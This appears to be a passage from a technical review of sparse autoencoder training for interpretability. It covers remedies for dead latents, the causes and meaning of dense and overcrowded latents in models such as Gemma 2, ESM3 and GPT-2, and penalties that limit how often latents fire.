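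At γ = 20, latents that lost the top-k competition recovered within about 200,000 steps with or without AuxK. The visible benefit of AuxK was a smaller number of latents with permanently negative pre-activations, even though it cannot train such latents.

The explanation depends on how an SAE learns the offset μ. At first, the latents most aligned with μ fire on every token and learn to reconstruct μ. Their decoder directions have length 1, so their activations must become large to match the length of μ. Once these latents have learned μ, their activations fall, and so does the activation needed to enter the top k, which lets many excluded latents start to fire. The same downward pressure pushes other latents below zero on every token, and they stay there.

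Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. It cancelled half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30. AuxK trains excluded latents while their pre-activations are still positive, which helps keep them above zero. AuxK prevented almost all collateral death up to γ = 20 but almost none at γ = 30, where the drop was too steep.

Latents that start with negative pre-activations on every token can revive only when the shared bias b_pre moves towards μ and removes their negative shift. When Simon and colleagues froze b_pre, these latents stayed dead for the whole run. When they let b_pre train, it learned large offsets slowly, and AuxK did not noticeably speed this up.

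| γ | Share of μ that b_pre had learned | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% | 200,000 |
| About 20 | about 90% | 2 million |
| 30 or more | 50–70% | 2 million |

The bias b_pre is slow partly because it has to move the whole distance to μ. An encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so a tiny change to a weight on a large dimension has a large effect, but a change to the bias isn't amplified this way. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001, an entry of b_pre can move only about 100 units in 100,000 steps. The offset in AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000, and after 100,000 steps b_pre had learned less than 0.3 percent of it.

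The live latents also slow the bias b_pre's approach to μ. They learn to reconstruct μ first, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move b_pre. In a test at γ = 20 with all other weights frozen, b_pre reached 99 percent of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87 percent after 1 million steps of normal training.

Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the offset, even though the initial death rate depends only on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98 percent of latents start dead on both. But the offset in ESM3 has a length of only about 500. After the same amount of training, 83 percent of latents were still dead on ESM3, compared with 98 percent on AlphaFold3.

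### Centering and whitening

Mean-centering sets b_pre to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the constant shift from every latent's pre-activation. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of training with neither centering nor AuxK. AuxK alone reduced this to about 25 percent, and centering alone kept it near zero.

Bricken and colleagues had already initialized b_pre at the centre of the data in 2023, and Gao and colleagues later did the same. Simon and colleagues explain when this matters. On GPT-2, where γ is low, centering changes little.

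The choice of centre can also matter, because a few tokens with extreme activations can pull the mean far from the typical token. Simon and colleagues instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The mean and geometric median nearly coincide in 15 of their 19 models. But on one layer of the text model ModernBERT, 55 percent of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89 percent with the mean and none with the geometric median.

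Centering helps but is not enough when the activations vary along too few directions. In Evo1, it still left 73 percent of latents dead at initialisation. Whitening reduced this share to zero. It splits the activations into their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so the activations vary equally in all directions.

Unlike centering, whitening changes what counts as a good reconstruction. After whitening, a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance counts equally in the loss, so the SAE devotes more of its dictionary to it. Simon and colleagues cite Saraswatula and Klindt's finding that whitening improves feature quality on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, but caution that the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth extracting.

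### Anthropic's 2025 method

In January 2025, Anthropic described two measures for JumpReLU SAEs that act on latents whether or not they have died.

The first is to set each latent's encoder bias before training so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on the average token at the start, whatever the dictionary size; in a dictionary of 1 million, that is 1 percent of them. Fitting each bias to the latent's own pre-activations cancels their constant shift and accounts for how much they vary. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero over the entire run, so the number of active latents can fall gradually.

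The second is the pre-activation loss, a small penalty for not firing. If latent i has pre-activation hᵢ, threshold θᵢ and decoder direction vᵢ, it adds

λ_P ‖vᵢ‖ max(0, θᵢ − hᵢ)

Anthropic sets the coefficient λ_P to 0.000003, compared with 10 to 20 for the sparsity penalty's coefficient. λ_P has to be very small because the penalty applies on every token where a latent is off. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 incurs the penalty on 99,999 tokens for every one on which it fires.

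Each gradient step on this penalty adds a little of the current input to the encoder row and slightly raises the bias. For a dead latent, these additions average out to the mean input, so the latent becomes easier to activate in general but is not directed towards the leftover error. The reconstruction loss shapes the latent's direction only once it fires. Unlike AuxK, the penalty also gives a gradient to latents whose pre-activations are negative on every token.

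Anthropic calls the pre-activation loss extremely helpful and considers the bias initialisation important for avoiding dead latents. But it published no rates of dead latents for either, and had not tested every part of the method separately.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. These relatives of SAEs use sparse latents to predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks. With JumpReLU and Anthropic's loss, 41.2 percent of latents were dead, compared with about 3 percent with TopK and AuxK.

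This does not show that AuxK is the better loss, because the activation functions and sparsity controls also differed. The transcoders also had no bias terms, so they could not use Anthropic's bias initialisation. Zhuo and colleagues found that many JumpReLU latents died if the penalty reduced L0 too quickly, so the penalty schedule may explain part of the gap.

### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* prevents deaths by linking each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction. In an ordinary SAE the two can drift apart, so that a latent detects one direction and writes another. The method requires their dot product to equal 1. If vᵢ is the decoder direction and qᵢ a freely trained vector, the encoder row is

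wᵢ = qᵢ + ((1 − qᵢ · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

For example, with vᵢ = (1, 0) and qᵢ = (0.2, 0.5), the row becomes (1, 0.5), so adding one unit of vᵢ to the input raises the pre-activation by 1. The dot product of the row and vᵢ is set to 1 because it must equal 1 when a single latent without biases reconstructs an input perfectly.

In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, the share of dead latents fell from about 20 percent to nearly zero on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The improvement also held for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The constraint does not guarantee these results, because it stops the encoder row from shrinking to zero but a sufficiently negative encoder bias could still keep a latent off on every token.

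The evidence on what the latents represent is weaker. In ordinary SAEs, the dot product correlates at 0.32 with the autointerp score, which measures how well a written explanation predicts when a latent is active. The dot product therefore accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation also doesn't show that forcing the dot product to 1 makes a latent easier to explain.

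A more direct test measured how well switching off a few latents removed an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. Aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma they did slightly worse up to an L0 of about 110 and better above it. Aligned SAEs trained with different random seeds also agreed more closely with each other, which suggests that their directions depend less on chance.

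### Do the additional latents represent anything?

Simon and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that preventing death lets an SAE represent more. Their count of 187 biological concepts on ESM3 also covered centered SAEs. A concept counted as recovered if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.)

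| Latents in dictionary | Concepts recovered without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary of 2,048 latents recovered more concepts than an uncentered one of 8,192. The number of live latents may explain most of this difference. In a similar experiment with k = 64 instead of 16, only about 1,400 of the 8,192 uncentered latents were live. If a similar number were live here, the small centered dictionary had more live latents than the large uncentered one, and both recovered about five concepts per 100 live latents.

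The gains from adding latents also shrink quickly. Doubling the centered dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents added only six concepts. The other new latents may represent properties outside the list, but this test doesn't measure whether they do.

On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, Simon and colleagues matched each true feature to its closest latent and averaged the cosine similarities. In an extreme case, with a γ of 40, the average was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. A set of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, the default sizes in their synthetic tests, would score about 0.35, so the uncentered SAE had learned almost nothing about the features.

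They also computed monosemanticity scores, which measure how similar a latent's most activating inputs are according to a separate model. With 8,192 latents on ESM3, centering doubled the number of latents that scored above 0.5 and more than tripled the number that scored above zero, from about 1,500 to about 5,000. Centering therefore produced more coherent latents in total, but a smaller share of the latents with scores above zero passed 0.5. This does not support the idea that the typical live latent became more monosemantic, at least on ESM3. On the vision model DINOv3, almost no latents had meaningful scores without centering, while most did with it.

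In Wang and colleagues' ratings, live latents were about equally consistent whether many or few others had died. This also suggests that the main gain from reviving dead latents is having more live ones.

All of these results compare whole dictionaries. In a centered SAE, most of the additional latents were never dead, so their quality is weak evidence about latents that died and came back. A direct test would record which latents AuxK revived during training and compare them with latents that never died but fire equally often, but none of these experiments does this.

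### Low death rates with poor dictionaries

A remedy can reduce the number of dead latents without improving the dictionary. Simon and colleagues rescaled each ESM3 activation vector to a standard mean and length. This reduced the share of dead latents to about 20 percent, but the SAE recovered fewer concepts than one trained without preprocessing, which had far more dead latents.

On Evo1, Wang and colleagues' initialisation, which starts all latents within the leading principal components, produced few dead latents only when it used one or two components. All the latents then started on a single line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary. A centered JumpReLU SAE had no dead latents on Evo1 or AlphaFold3, but its L0 was above 640, more than ten times the target of 64.

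SynthSAEBench offers a clearer test because its true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. One of these, the Matching Pursuit SAE, selects latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the remaining error. It never had dead latents and gave the best reconstructions, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved but its latents matched the features even less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was exploiting the overlap between features.

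The choice of cut-off for death matters on this benchmark too. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs had a noticeable number of dead latents even with AuxK. So did Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on to each reconstruct the input on their own. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive in the window used to detect death. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

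Suppose a latent fires on average once in 5 million samples. It has an 82 percent chance of staying silent in a test of 1 million samples, the size they used, but only a 14 percent chance in a window of 10 million. It would therefore probably count as dead in the first test and live in the second. With a 10-million window, AuxK could train this latent only about 14 percent of the time, because each firing removes it from the dead pool. The ordinary loss would train it only when it fires. Some other losses therefore target latents that are live but rarely used.

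### The leftover error as a target

Ghost gradients and AuxK both treat the reconstruction error as a sign of what the dictionary is missing. Missing features can contribute to that error, but it also has other sources.

The L1 penalty is one reason a revived latent can duplicate a live one. For example, a live latent might represent a direction u of length 1 and receive the input 3u. With a penalty coefficient of 1, its activation z minimises (3 − z)² + z, so z is 2.5 and the leftover error is 0.5u. A dead latent trained on this error learns the direction u, which the dictionary already has. Once both latents fire, the loss on this input depends only on the sum of their activations, so training on it doesn't push them apart.

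TopK SAEs do not have this shrinkage, but their reconstruction error includes features whose latents narrowly missed the top k on that token. AuxK can therefore also train a dead latent towards a feature that another latent already represents.

It is unclear whether dead latents often return as duplicates. Anthropic reported that its 2023 setup, which used resampling, frequently produced many nearly identical latents in large dictionaries. These could be revived latents, but Anthropic did not trace the cause.

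Standard AuxK trains every dead latent in a Matryoshka SAE on the error of the full dictionary. But a latent among the first 128 also has to help that small group reconstruct the input on its own, and the group's error is much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead trained each dead latent on the error of the smallest group that contains it. This left fewer latents dead and matched the true features better, especially at low L0. The better match could come from better directions for the revived latents or from having more live latents.

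Centering, by contrast, only removes a constant shift. Each latent then learns its direction from the ordinary reconstruction loss, in competition with all the others, rather than from an assigned target. This avoids training idle latents on errors that other latents should correct. But centering cannot prevent deaths caused by a strong sparsity penalty or a high learning rate, so a centered SAE may still need AuxK or a gentler training schedule.

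## Dense latents and overcrowded latents

Dense latents are the opposite problem to dead ones, but they are not necessarily overcrowded. A latent is overcrowded if it stands for several distinct features, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million. Researchers have often dismissed dense latents as noise, partly because a latent that is active on a third of all text seems unlikely to have a single meaning.

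### Frequency and meaning come apart

A latent that tracks position in the text can have a single meaning and still be dense, because every token has a position. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in a range of SAEs for GPT-2 small and found that the top two were always the same. One is more active later in the context and fires on about 40 percent of tokens. The other is more active earlier and fires on about 35 percent.

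A latent can be overcrowded even if it rarely fires. Suppose legal language and Latin phrases each occur on 0.05 percent of tokens, often together, and a single latent covers both. It fires on less than 0.1 percent of tokens, but someone who sees it fire cannot tell whether the token involves legal language, a Latin phrase or both.

A latent can also fire constantly without representing any feature of the text. Simon and colleagues found that latents aligned with the mean activation vector fire on every token early in training. If such a latent ends up encoding only the constant offset, its activation gives no information about the text, and a bias could replace it.

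| Latent | Firing frequency | Features it stands for | Effect of forcing it to fire less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the context | about 40% | one | Other latents must cover part of the range |
| Legal language and Latin phrases | under 0.1% | two | None needed, since it is already rare |
| Constant offset | 100% | none | A bias or other latents take over the offset |

Measuring firing frequency only takes counting. Detecting overcrowding requires knowing the true features, so the clearest evidence comes from synthetic data.

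### Too few active latents

An L0 that is too low is one cause of overcrowding. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE with too few active latents can reduce its error by merging features that occur together.

Their smallest example has two features with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of tokens, both features occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent per token. If that latent points along f₁, it reconstructs feature 1 perfectly but misses feature 2 whenever both are present. The average squared error is

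0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

If the latent instead points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the error is 0.308 when feature 1 occurs alone and 0.077 when both occur:

0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

The mixed latent does much better in this calculation, which fixes the SAE's second latent at f₂. If the second latent can move too, it can point along f₁ + f₂ while the first stays at f₁, which brings the error to zero. But then one latent represents the combination and none represents feature 2 by itself.

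The result also holds for rare features. If both groups of tokens were a thousand times rarer, both errors would shrink by the same factor. The mixed latent would still have the lower error, and it would fire on only 0.08 percent of tokens.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for SAEs without biases. If the latent for one feature fires while the latent for another active feature does not, tilting the first latent slightly towards the second feature lowers the expected error. Training therefore moves the latents away from the correct directions even if they start there.

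They tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of samples, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. With a correlation of −0.4, they gained a negative component instead. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a small negative component of "Harry Potter".

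The mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated, although the proof requires only that they sometimes occur together. This is probably because the trained SAEs had biases, which can supply the average contribution of an uncorrelated feature.

In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary, even though every latent in the trained SAE mixed features. SAE designs are usually ranked by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which here would place the wrong dictionary first. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, but when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features.

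For language models, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If many latents absorb part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09.

In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers near that L0, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs in the survey have an L0 below 100, so overcrowding may be common. The similarity measure is better for detecting an L0 that is far too low than for finding the best value, because it often changes little above 200.

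### Too many active latents

An L0 that is too high causes other problems. In the 50-feature test, an SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, although many of its latents were still correct. In GPT-2 small, a very high k produced the solutions described earlier, where many latents stay on and together act like principal components.

Gao and colleagues also measured how widely each latent affects the model's output. They switched off one latent at a time and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed at that position and later ones. The effective share of scores that changed was 10 to 14 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single number in the residual stream. Raising k narrowed the effects at first, but they broadened again at k = 512, where many latents were dense. Dense latents at this k therefore look less like separate features, though the measurement covers whole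 dictionaries, not individual dense latents.

The best L0 may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of less mixing in some latents and more in others. They suspect this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK cannot correct this because, unlike JumpReLU, it applies one threshold to all latents.

Dense latents can also become more common without a high L0. In February 2024, Anthropic reported on SAEs that replaced the L1 penalty on an activation x with

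(A/B) tanh(Bx)

This penalty has the same slope as an L1 penalty for small activations, but it levels off at A/B, so it doesn't shrink strong activations. SAEs trained with it preserved more of the model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a larger number of frequently active latents, the most frequent of which were active more than 10 percent of the time.

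Anthropic could not explain the link. One theory was that L1 prevents dense latents because it keeps pushing down strong activations. The simplest version of this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty would also remove them, but it did not. Anthropic put the method aside, though its January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs again includes a tanh penalty. Such a penalty does not always produce a poor dictionary, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on synthetic data that this recipe settled near the correct L0 for a wide range of penalty strengths.

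### Retraining without the dense subspace

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents are by-products of training. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the final layer (layer 25) of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

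With the dense subspace removed, the new SAEs learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAEs still learned many. This held for both dictionary sizes. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

If training kept some latents on regardless of the data, the new SAEs would have developed dense latents too. The experiment therefore shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that this something is a feature. A latent that only carries the constant offset would also disappear if its direction were missing from the data. Some dense latents may be of this kind, since Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a group that closely aligns with the SAE's decoder bias.

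The 2025 workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compares SAEs trained with different random seeds. The subspace of the dense latents was stable across seeds, but the individual latents were not.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two features are active on every token, along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and have the values 3 and 1 on some token. Then

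(3, 1) = 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1)

When both features are active, both dictionaries use two latents, so sparsity does not favor the true directions. When only the first feature is active, the true dictionary can represent (3, 0) with one latent, while the other still needs two. An SAE can thus separate features using tokens where some of them are absent, but dense features are rarely absent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the features in it.

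### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose directions are nearly opposite. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent i, it is the highest value over all other latents j of

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where w is the encoder row and v the decoder direction. If both cosines are close to −1, the product is close to 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

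A likely reason is that SAE activations cannot be negative. If a property varies in both directions around a central value, as position does, one latent has to cover the values above the centre and another the values below it. The pair represents one axis but counts as two dense latents.

Gao and colleagues had seen opposite pairs in 2024 and interpreted them differently. In GPT-2 small, a latent for the first token and one for repetitive text each seemed to always have an opposite partner, and the less frequent latent of each pair was uninterpretable. They suggested that training had failed, so that one latent cancelled out the other's false activations.

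Two latents can cancel only if they fire on the same token, whereas the two halves of an axis should never fire together. The workshop abstract reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner with which they never co-occur, which supports the axis explanation. Gao and colleagues did not report how often both latents in their pairs fired at once, so those pairs could still be an exception.

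### What dense latents respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then classified the dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They used an automated test for each class, with a cut-off they describe as reasonable rather than exact.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
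| Context-binding | The topic that is current in a particular text | Over 75% of changes from steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on next-token scores | Over 20% of the encoder row lies in the 10 weakest directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most raised or most lowered tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
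| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The evidence is stronger for latents that track paragraphs than for those that track meaningful words. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they seem to follow paragraph structure. For meaningful words, the AUC was about 0.8 for many latents in early layers. This AUC is the average of two shares: the share of tokens activating the latent that are meaningful words, and the share of other tokens that are not. An AUC of 0.8 therefore means an average error of 20 percent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also chose this broad category only after narrower parts of speech had predicted the latents' activation less well.

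The alphabet latents show that firing frequency indicates little about meaning. Layer 25 has 114 of them, but only 21 are dense. One that affects tokens starting with R fires on 16 percent of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "br" fires on 0.6 percent. Both have the same kind of effect, but the first covers a broader category. However, the test for alphabet latents checks only which tokens a latent's direction promotes or suppresses, not whether the latent fires at the right moments.

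The six classes cover less than half of all dense latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy combinations of sparse features, which would make those latents both dense and overcrowded.

In April 2025, Anthropic gave plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. These included latents for commas, newlines and places where a sentence is likely to end. Anthropic suspects that all ten have some interpretable role, because a transcoder this large could have split them into many rarer latents but didn't. It found no opposite pairs among the ten.

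Other interpretability tests are less favourable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band and focused its main test on latents that are active less often. In that test, a judge has to identify one intruder mixed in with four excerpts on which a latent is active. This suits latents that respond to something visible in the excerpt, but a latent that responds to position in a document could fail, because text from late in one document need not resemble text from late in another.

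Scores can also be too high. Gao and colleagues found that latents in one very dense dictionary were easy to explain only because they fired so often. If a latent is active on 90 percent of tokens, the explanation "always active" has an F1 score of 0.95 without identifying what the latent represents.

### Changing the model along a dense direction

Interventions provide stronger evidence, because they test whether the model uses a direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did this for two of their classes.

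Nullspace latents mostly read from directions that have almost no effect on the next-token scores computed by the model's final matrix. At layer 25, only 0.4 percent of latents meet the cut-off, but three-quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40 percent of the SAE's dense latents. It is hard to tell from text what nullspace latents respond to.

Their effect is probably indirect. Before computing the scores, Gemma rescales the activation vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector has a value of 3 in a direction that directly affects the scores and 4 in one that does not. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the 3 to 0.6. Without the 4, the 3 would become 1. A large value in a direction that does not directly affect the scores therefore shrinks them all and makes the model's predictions less certain.

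To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation's value along each latent's direction with a constant and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens. This changed entropy much more for some nullspace directions than for 50 randomly chosen latents. For the strongest pair, removing the direction lowered entropy, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Both results fit the proposed mechanism. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so classifying a latent as nullspace does not establish its function.

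Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one document to the next. In one article, a pair of these latents in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered Gemma towards each side of such a pair. They gave it a text of at least 400 tokens, removed the pair's contribution and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled more. For the best pairs, more than 75 percent of the changes from the unsteered continuation went in the intended direction, compared with about half if steering had changed the topic at random.

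For 11 of the most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. This suggests that the directions track whatever the current topic is, so they can represent different things at different times. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues do not rule out that the directions could instead represent an abstract property that is hard to describe.

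Such a latent does not clearly belong to either category. It refers to many topics across documents, but if it is a pointer, it has one role. Splitting it into a separate latent for each topic would hide that role.

### Latents that cancel each other out

Switching off a latent that has no function of its own can also have a large effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which the first principal component accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often concentrated on the first token of a text. Subtracting the mean does not remove them, because they differ between tokens.

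An SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. Suppose it points along (1, 0) and has a value of 10. One latent in that direction can represent it with an activation of 10. Two latents along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also represent it, each with an activation of 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Delisle and Tan call such latents "tiles". The training loss of a TopK SAE doesn't favor the single latent over the tiles as long as both solutions fit within k.

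Switching off one of these two tiles leaves (5, 8.7) or (5, −8.7). This removes half of the component and exposes a large error in an unrelated direction, which the two tiles had cancelled between them. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that lay outside the principal component, and this caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage done by switching off the whole latent. The model's predictions suffered mainly because the cancellation failed, so the damage does not show that the latent represented anything important.

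Tiles made up about 1 percent of live latents in each model. At most 2.6 percent of them reappeared in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 44 to 68 percent of latents across whole dictionaries. The few latents that closely matched the principal component appeared in every run. Gemma 2 2B had two of these, which is consistent with the pair of opposite latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found for this component.

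Tiles are not always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fire almost only on the first token of a text. The underlying problem is that TopK does not penalise the size of activations. The two tiles above need a total activation of 20, twice as much as the single latent, so an L1 penalty is lower for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared across seeds rose from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. A tanh penalty also increases little as activations become large, so tiling might explain part of Anthropic's 2024 result, but this is only a conjecture.

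### Telling function from artifact

The pair that regulates entropy has the best-established function of any dense latents, because intervening on it changed the output as the mechanism predicts, while intervening on random latents had much less effect. Context-binding directions also influence what the model writes, although their exact meaning is uncertain. The evidence for position latents is correlational, but the correlations are strong, and similar latents appear in both GPT-2 and Gemma. Alphabet and meaningful-word latents may plausibly have a role, but this is unproven.

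Tiles and latents that only carry the offset are artifacts. The always-on latents that appear at very high k probably are too. Principal-component latents are harder to classify because their direction is real and recurs across seeds, but it may reflect the size of massive activations rather than anything about the text.

A good test has to examine both the latent and its direction. Researchers can first subtract the mean and the first principal component, retrain the SAE and check whether the latent is still needed. They can then compare SAEs trained with different seeds. For dense latents, they should compare whole subspaces, because a real dense feature may appear as a different mixture in each run. Finally, they can change the model's own activations along the direction and check for a specific effect they predicted, using random directions as a control. Switching off a latent inside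 the SAE is not enough, because the effect may come from disrupting its cancellation with other latents.

No dense latent has gone through all of these steps in the work described above. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues intervened on individual directions but did not test whether the same latents recur across seeds. Delisle and Tan compared seeds but grouped latents by direction, not by how often they fire.

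## Spreading activity across a dictionary by penalty or quota

Reviving dead latents changes only the latents that fire least often. A designer can also try to control how often every latent fires, an idea that predates the use of SAEs on language models.

Early sparse autoencoders had units with values between 0 and 1, and the designer chose a target average ρ, such as 0.05. If unit i has an average activation of ρ̂ᵢ, the loss adds

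ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂ᵢ) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ᵢ))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coin flips with probabilities ρ and ρ̂ᵢ. It is zero when the average ρ̂ᵢ equals the target ρ, and it rises as ρ̂ᵢ moves away in either direction. With a target of 0.05, an average of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.09 and an average of 0.01 gives 0.04, so units are penalized for being active too rarely as well as too often.

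Winner-take-all autoencoders instead use a rule called lifetime sparsity, which keeps the largest few percent of each unit's activations in a batch and sets the rest to zero. Every unit then fires on the same share of inputs, as it does under Feature Choice with equal quotas.

Both methods give all units the same target, but some features in text are much more common than others. A comma appears in most paragraphs, while the name of a particular enzyme may appear once in millions of tokens. Newer methods are designed to limit extreme frequencies without forcing all latents to fire equally often.

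### A penalty that grows with frequency

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, March 2025) proposed a penalty that applies only to latents that fire very often. An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the total amount of firing, so one latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 400 latents that each fire on 0.1 percent. Training keeps the dense latent if it reduces reconstruction error more than the 400 sparse ones would.

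Their version adds a term that is quadratic in frequency. If fᵢ is the fraction of the batch on which latent i fires, the penalty has the form

λ Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

The linear part is the usual L0 penalty. The constant f₀ sets the frequency above which the quadratic part exceeds the linear part. The penalty's derivative with respect to firing frequency is λ(1 + 2fᵢ/f₀). With f₀ at 10 percent, this is 1.02λ for a latent that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, 3λ at 10 percent and 9λ at 40 percent. A dense latent therefore has to reduce the error much more per firing than a sparse one to stay dense.

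In these SAEs, the gradient of the penalty reaches only the JumpReLU thresholds. It raises the threshold of a latent that fires often, so the latent stops firing on the tokens that activate it most weakly.

A simpler penalty would drop the linear part and use Σ fᵢ² alone. For a fixed average frequency, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the variance of the frequencies, so it removes rare latents as well as dense ones. The added penalty for additional firing is proportional to fᵢ, so a rare latent can fire more often with almost no added penalty.

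If two latents fire on 0.19 and 0.01 percent of tokens, moving both to 0.1 percent leaves their total firing rate unchanged but cuts the squared penalty by 45 percent. The same change lowers the combined penalty, with f₀ at 10 percent, by less than 1 percent, so the combined penalty does little to even out their rates.

### The test on Gemma 2

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs trained with the new penalty against a standard JumpReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

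The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and left the rest of the histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Some loss was to be expected because the penalty no longer optimises L0 alone.

Their autointerp score was the rank correlation between a latent's true activations on new text and the activations a language model estimated from a written explanation of the latent.

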